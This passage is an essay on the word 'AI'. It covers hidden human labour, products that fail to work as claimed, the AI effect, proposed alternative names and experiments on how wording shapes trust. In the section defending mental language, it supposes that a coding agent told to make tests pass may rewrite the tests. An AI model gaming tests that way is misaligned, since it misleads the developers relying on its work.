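The Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, began touring Europe in the late eighteenth century with a human player hidden in its cabinet. By the prosecutors' account, Nate also hid human workers behind a supposed machine. But people do most of the hidden work in AI before anyone uses the product. They label pictures, write sample answers for fine-tuning, and compare a model's answers so that reinforcement learning can reward the better ones.

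Pay for the people who help train AI systems varies widely. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a filter OpenAI needed. *The Guardian* found in September 2025 that people in the United States who rated the answers of Google's models started at $16 an hour. A month later Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train models, said it was paying more than 30,000 people an average of over $85 an hour. The growing demand for specialists makes sense, since people without specialist knowledge can do little to improve a model that already answers ordinary questions well.

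Nobody has a good count of these workers. The World Bank's 2023 estimate of how many people do paid tasks online ranges from 154 million to 435 million, and it includes translators, designers and many others whose work is unrelated to AI.

Other people step in while the product is running. In 2024 *The Information* reported that about 1,000 people in India helped run Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where cameras and sensors track what customers take. It said staff had reviewed 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon called this inaccurate and said people checked only a small minority of purchases. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 people on duty at any time to advise some 3,000 cars. With about 43 cars per person, these staff could not be driving the whole fleet remotely.

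Whether hidden human work makes an AI product a sham depends mainly on when people do it. The machine is not doing the job if people complete each task as it comes in, but it may well be if they only labelled examples earlier to train it. Chatbot replies appear faster than anyone could type them, so the human work behind them was done earlier.

The people who prepared the data may still deserve better pay and some recognition, and customers may want to know about them for their own reasons. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* traced leaked pictures taken by test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet, to workers in Venezuela who had been labelling objects in images of people's homes. The manufacturer said the testers had agreed to be recorded, but the testers probably had not imagined that somebody would look at the recordings.

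### Guest's abacus

The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest thinks that every kind of AI hides human thought. In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (Guest, 2026), she builds this into her definition of AI, which is a relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to do some of their thinking. An abacus counts as AI under this definition, and so does an alarm clock, which replaced people like Mary Smith, who woke London dockers in 1931 by shooting at their windows with a peashooter.

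Guest then asks whether the relationship enhances a person's thinking, replaces it harmlessly or displaces it, which means that the person loses a skill or never acquires it. An abacus enhances arithmetic, because it is useless to anyone who cannot work the beads. A pocket calculator is harmless to an adult who can already add but harmful to a child who is still learning. In the 2025 preprint of the article, Guest classes digital computers as harmful because they displaced human computers, many of them women, and helped to erase them from history. When NASA began to use electronic computers, engineers had one of these women, Katherine Johnson, check the trajectory the machine had calculated.

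The approach has a clear advantage over the usual definitions, because it makes us ask who used to do a task and who does it now. It is less convincing about current AI. Guest puts all language models, image generators and chatbots in the harmful group, but her verdict on the calculator depended on who was using it, and the same should apply to a chatbot. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay without reading it is like the child with the calculator. A mathematician such as Bryce Kerr, who uses AI to help him work through a proof himself, seems more like the person with the abacus.

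Guest also writes that exploited workers do much of what we take to be automated. This fits the allegations against Nate, but Guest does not distinguish between answering a question and preparing a machine to answer it. The claim also leaves out training in which no person judges the answers, such as reinforcement learning with automatic checks. People still choose the tasks and write the checks, so human thought remains part of the process, though further removed from each answer.

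### Does it work, and who answers for it?

A product can use real AI, with no people secretly doing the work, and still not work as claimed. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst argued that companies, journalists, policymakers and many critics tend to overlook this possibility. They ask whether a system is fair or transparent, or whether it might become too powerful, but assume that it does what its makers say.

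Raji and her colleagues sorted the failures into four groups. Some systems attempt the impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. Others have faults in their design or construction. A third group works in the laboratory but breaks down when conditions change. In the fourth, the makers have exaggerated what the product can do. Demanding fairness does not help with the first group, because a criminality detector that is equally useless for everyone would pass many fairness tests.

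A product can really use AI and still work much less well than its seller claims. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, but according to the FTC, its accuracy on ordinary text was 53 per cent, hardly better than chance. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* explains that the developers had trained the model almost entirely on academic writing, although the company said that its training data included blog posts and Wikipedia. The FTC has ordered Workado to stop making claims about accuracy without reliable evidence.

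A more serious example is a model by the software company Epic, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays. The model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, though it raised an alarm for 18 per cent of all patients. Epic disputed the study and later revised the model. The model was a form of logistic regression, which the European Commission's guidelines mention as possibly too basic to be AI, but whether it was called AI made no difference to the patients' risk.

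The label can also help an organisation avoid blame. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. When Moffatt claimed the money, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay, because a company is responsible for what is on its website.

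But organisations can hide behind any computer system, whether or not they call it AI. The British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 1999, and for years its errors made money appear to be missing from local branches. More than 900 people who ran those branches were convicted of theft, false accounting and similar offences, largely because the courts trusted the system. Horizon had no machine learning and nobody marketed it as intelligent, so getting rid of the term "AI" would not have helped its victims. They needed someone to check whether the system worked.

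### Whatever machines have not done yet

Defenders of the label object that people stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. In the 1970s the computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed this by defining intelligence as whatever machines have not done yet. Researchers call the pattern the "AI effect". For example, the search method A*, published in 1968, came out of a project to build a robot that could plan its own movements. Similar methods now find routes for drivers, but few drivers would say that an AI is guiding them.

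The AI effect makes the field look less successful than it has been, because only its successes stop being called AI. It can also keep people from noticing when AI affects them. Someone who thinks of AI as chatbots may not realise that a trained model decided whether to block her bank card.

However, changing one's mind about a test is sometimes reasonable. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When Deep Blue first played Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not. Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess, so he had good reason to conclude that his guess was wrong.

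It is suspicious when critics change the standard only after a machine has met it and never explain what was wrong with the old one. Bringsjord and his colleagues avoided half of this problem by publishing their conditions for real learning in advance. A critic who now says that proofs never mattered should explain why they seemed to matter in 2018. The same goes for enthusiasts who announce general intelligence after every new record and then quietly choose a harder test.

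The phrase "just statistics" has a different weakness, which is that nobody can use it to predict what a model will do. It is as true of the line y = 1.75x as of the model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock was also trained statistically, and nobody could have guessed from this that it would multiply cosines. The phrase does fairly describe how training works, and it is a useful correction for anyone who thinks that a chatbot has a little person inside.

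Belittling names can lead people to overlook what software can do. A manager who thinks of an agent as a text predictor, for example, may give it the password to the company's database without considering that the text it predicts can include a command to delete everything. Exaggerated names lead people to trust software with jobs it cannot do.

### Other names

Critics have proposed many replacements for "AI". *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) uses "probabilistic automation systems". Bender also calls language models "synthetic text extruding machines". In a list of questions and answers in *Stochastic Parrots*, she says she has never called "AI" a stochastic parrot, because she rejects the term "AI". The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested "applied statistics" in 2023. Stefano Quintarelli, a former member of the Italian parliament, proposed "Systematic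 Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", mainly so that people would hear how silly it is to ask whether a SALAMI has feelings.

| Name | What it makes clear | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Applied statistics | Training finds regularities in data | The difference between a fitted line and a language model |
| Probabilistic automation system | People have handed a task to a machine that can go wrong by chance | Which task, and that programs such as Deep Blue do not rely on chance |
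| Synthetic text extruding machine | No person wrote the text | That some of the text is a working program or a valid proof |
| SALAMI | The name is no evidence of a mind | Everything the product does |
| Large language model | What kind of program it is | That many also handle images, and that products add search, memory and other tools |
| Automated decision system | Software is deciding something about people | How it decides, and who chose to use it |
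| The name of the job, such as "transcription software" | What a buyer should test | That the same model may do many other jobs |

"Synthetic text extruding machine" is the least neutral of these. It vividly described the models of 2020, which mostly produced text for people to read, but it is a poor description of an agent that queries a database and corrects its calculation after finding that the prices are in cents. "Large language model" remains more accurate because it doesn't imply anything about how well the model works, but it doesn't help a job applicant understand what happens to her application.

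Lawmakers often prefer the term "automated decision system", which suits their purpose because it covers neural networks, hand-written rules and programs like Horizon. In *Talking about ‘AI’*, Steinbrueck (2026) asks journalists in particular to use more exact terms, since "AI" can now mean a technology, a field of research, an industry, a marketing buzzword or even an ideology. An article about a hospital could usually say "a model that predicts sepsis" instead of "AI" without becoming much longer.

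Even a name that describes a program's task can mislead, as Drew McDermott warned when he mocked a routine called UNDERSTAND. Workado called its product an "AI Content Detector", but the evidence did not support "Content Detector", the more specific part of the name.

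## Does the wording change what people think and buy?

Critics of the words "learning" and "AI" mostly assume that these words give people false beliefs about machines. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that saying neural networks "learn" has created "a false equivalence between statistical optimization and biological thought". To test whether the wording misleads people in this way, psychologists can describe the same system to different people in different words.

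### The ELIZA effect

People attributed minds to programs long before companies sold chatbots. Some users confided in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which worked by matching patterns. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", a rule took the words between "you" and "me" and put them into a ready-made question, "What makes you think I hate you?" The program had no information about hatred or the person typing.

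Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can show almost no knowledge of the world without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users assumed the same about the program.

According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to see mental abilities in even simple computers. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University found that people were polite to computers. Participants rated a computer's performance more highly when that computer collected the rating than when another one did, but denied that they would ever do this.

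ELIZA is weaker evidence that the word "AI" misleads people than it may seem, because its users were responding to what the program typed, not to a description of it. A chatbot that writes "I understand how you feel" might have the same effect on people who have only heard it called a text predictor.

### One system, several names

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) gave each of 397 people, most of them in Britain, one of ten terms and asked them to rate what it referred to on scales from 1 to 5. For human-like qualities such as having intentions, "artificial intelligence" averaged 2.39, "machine learning" 2.09 and "computer program" 1.76. "Artificial intelligence" suggested a mind more than most of the other terms did, but its average was still below the scale's midpoint of 3. People also thought it more capable than a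 "sophisticated statistical model" (4.01 against 3.44), though a plain "computer" scored 4.23. The name made no significant difference to whether people thought the system would do better than a person at thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

In a second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. In one story, a system rates his performance at a call centre from the content and tone of his calls. In the other, it assigns him a machine part to check in a factory. The researchers changed only the term for the decision-maker, and people rated their trust in it from 1 to 7.

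| Who or what decides | Rating Chris's calls | Assigning a part to check |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

At the call centre, people trusted the "statistical model" 1.19 points more than the "artificial intelligence", a difference of about one standard deviation, which psychologists would call large. But in the factory, they trusted the statistical model least. The job mattered more than the name, since trust in the "artificial intelligence" nearly doubled from one story to the other. Each average comes from only 40 to 48 people, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. People may also associate the names with different things since ChatGPT.

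The name "AI" had the lowest score at the call centre, although critics worry that it makes people trust software too much. The same name can help in one setting and hurt in another, so the results give little basis for predicting how people will react to Trump's new name, "Super Intelligence".

### "AI" on the box

The name can also put buyers off. Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu ran experimental surveys with more than 1,000 American adults. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) reports that people consistently liked products less when the description mentioned AI. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a television that differed only in whether they included the words "artificial intelligence", and the group that saw those words was less inclined to buy it.

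The researchers attribute this to lower "emotional trust", roughly how comfortable people feel relying on a product. According to Fortune (2024), both this trust and willingness to buy were lower for products people considered riskier, such as cars. However, participants only said what they would buy, and people do not always buy what they say they will. They were also consumers, so the results do not show how the word affects investors, such as the backers of the shopping app Nate.

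*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) compared people with different levels of knowledge about AI, rather than different wordings. In data from several countries and six further studies, people who knew less about AI were typically keener to use it. They were more likely to find it magical, and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require uniquely human qualities. Their greater interest did not come from thinking AI more capable or more ethical.

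This is compatible with Cicek's results, since the average shopper may be wary of "AI" even if the least informed shoppers are less wary than the rest. But it gives companies an awkward incentive not to explain AI, because Longoni and her two co-authors point out that explaining it may make it less appealing. A summary of their study for marketers, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It*, warns that stressing AI's "magic" may lead customers to overestimate it.

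### Brains, children and thieves

Human-like language about technology has become more common among researchers. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured it by removing the name of a system from a sentence and having a language model predict which pronoun belonged in the gap:

score = ln[P("he" or "she") ÷ P("it")]

A score of 1 means a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely as "it". The average score rose between 2007 and 2023 in about 600,000 computer science and statistics abstracts. "Learn" was one of the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences. News headlines about the papers scored higher than the abstracts, but their scores did not clearly rise over time.

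Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured the share of computer science abstracts with at least one sentence better suited to describing a person than a thing. The share grew from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024, and reached 48 per cent among papers on large language models.

These figures measure wording, not beliefs. One high-scoring sentence is about a system that "must decide whether to admit" a job, meaning accept a task for processing. An engineer could easily write this without believing the system has a mind.

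Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". The most common of the 11,790 usable answers compared AI to a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) or a search engine (9 per cent). About 4 per cent compared it to a child, often because it learns and grows. Human-like metaphors became 34 per cent more common between May 2023 and August 2024.

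People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. Demographics, the date and how much people used AI explained 12 per cent of the differences in trust. Adding the metaphors, and how human, warm and competent they made AI seem, raised this to 21 per cent. But the survey cannot show that the metaphors caused the trust. Someone may call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it, and chatbots improved while the survey was running.

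### Does "think" mislead more than "mechanism"?

Two experiments tested human-like wording more directly, and neither found much effect. For one of them, *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga, Emily Bender and colleagues, 2024), the researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two programs that give legal recommendations. In each pair, one product chosen at random had a human-like description and the other a plain one. About 640 people chose which product in each pair they would trust for their own use. They picked the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, a 51 to 49 split that could easily be chance. Human-like wording did seem to increase trust in the recommendation systems and personal assistants, but the researchers made so many comparisons that a few would probably have looked significant anyway.

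Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people in the United States seven or eight pages to read about either language models or recommendation systems. In the human-like version, nobody fully understands "how they think", while in the plain version nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions on matters such as whether AI would replace doctors and who is to blame when it causes harm. The analysis covered 815 people and used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

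Bayes factor = P(data, if wording matters) ÷ P(data, if it does not)

With both subjects combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which concerned how good AI would become at teaching. A separate group read articles warning that AI could be catastrophic and came away with a lower opinion of its effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000). People's opinions could therefore change in a single session, but they changed because of the articles' claims, not the choice of verbs.

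When asked who was to blame, readers of both versions ranked the user, the developer and the AI system in much the same way. This is some evidence against Bender and Inie's argument that human-like wording lets developers escape responsibility.

However, the plain version still contained the phrases "deep learning" and "AI boom", so the experiment did not test those names. Reading a few pages also cannot reproduce the effect of hearing for years that machines learn. Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure might matter, and that even a small effect could be important across a whole population.

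The two experiments seem to conflict with those of Langer and Cicek, but how much information participants had may explain much of the difference. Langer's participants knew almost nothing about the system except its name and its job, whereas Hou's had several pages of explanation. A name probably matters most when people have little other information, as when they read a headline or the label on a box.

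### What people do

Most of these experiments recorded opinions, and there is less evidence about behaviour. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed some participants videos of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and showed others no video. All 470 participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups.

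Nine months later, the researchers found the same effect in a study of 604 people, who also used a model's answers to look up facts. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. This is a useful change in behaviour, but the videos differed in their claims as well as their wording. All three included the same explanation of how the models "learned from data", so the word "learned" cannot account for the differences.

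*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which wording affected what people did. Participants preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and were more likely to follow its advice.

An impressive description can also leave users less satisfied, which seems a good commercial reason not to exaggerate. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues told some people that a chatbot was like a toddler and others that it was like a trained professional. People were more willing to try an assistant that sounded competent, but after using the chatbot they were more satisfied if its description had promised less.

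### In defence of mental words

Describing a system in mental terms often helps people predict what it will do, which is why Dennett recommended the intentional stance. Suppose a developer tells an agent to keep changing a program until it passes its tests. A developer who thinks of the agent as trying to make the tests pass can foresee that it may rewrite the tests. Describing the agent as multiplying large tables of numbers is equally true but wouldn't help the developer foresee this.

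Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to depend less on human comparisons but acknowledge that these have been productive. For example, language models got better at multi-step problems when users told them to think step by step. Cheng and colleagues describe a "double bind" in which people have to address systems in human terms to use them well, but human metaphors cause misconceptions about those systems.

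Plain wording, though intended to be more accurate, causes misconceptions too. In the experiment by Inie and colleagues, the human-like description of an assistant called Cameron said it was "powered by artificial intelligence", and the plain description replaced this with "automatic pattern matching". A participant who read the plain version wrongly believed that Cameron wasn't AI, and said they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another chose a legal program because "this one doesn't use neural networks", although the researchers had only left the term out of its description.

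Mental words mislead when a system lacks something that the word would imply about a person. Saying that the model fine-tuned by Berglund and colleagues "knew" who composed "Abyssal Melodies" would have led listeners to expect it to recognise the composer's name too, but it could not. Sinha makes a similar objection to "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements. The word suggests that the model normally perceives the truth and has briefly stopped, but it produces true and false statements by the same process. "Made it up" avoids that suggestion, though it is also a mental phrase.

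### Advice for a writer

The experiments suggest that writers should focus more on the information they give readers than on individual verbs. An article about software that reads X-rays should explain what the software looks for, how often it is wrong and whether a radiologist checks the result. "AI" is worth using once to tell readers what kind of product it is, as long as the article then becomes more specific.

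Replacing "AI" with a vaguer term is not an improvement. In Washington State University's *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust*, Gursoy and colleagues advise luxury businesses to say "high-tech" or "advanced technology" instead. This may well sell more hotel rooms, but it is worse for guests who want to know whether a person will answer the phone.

None of these experiments shows that "learns" misleads people, so the reason to use the word carefully is accuracy. "The software learns from every scan" implies that the software will improve with use. If its parameters stay fixed after a hospital installs it, "the developers trained it on 100,000 scans" is more accurate and hardly longer.
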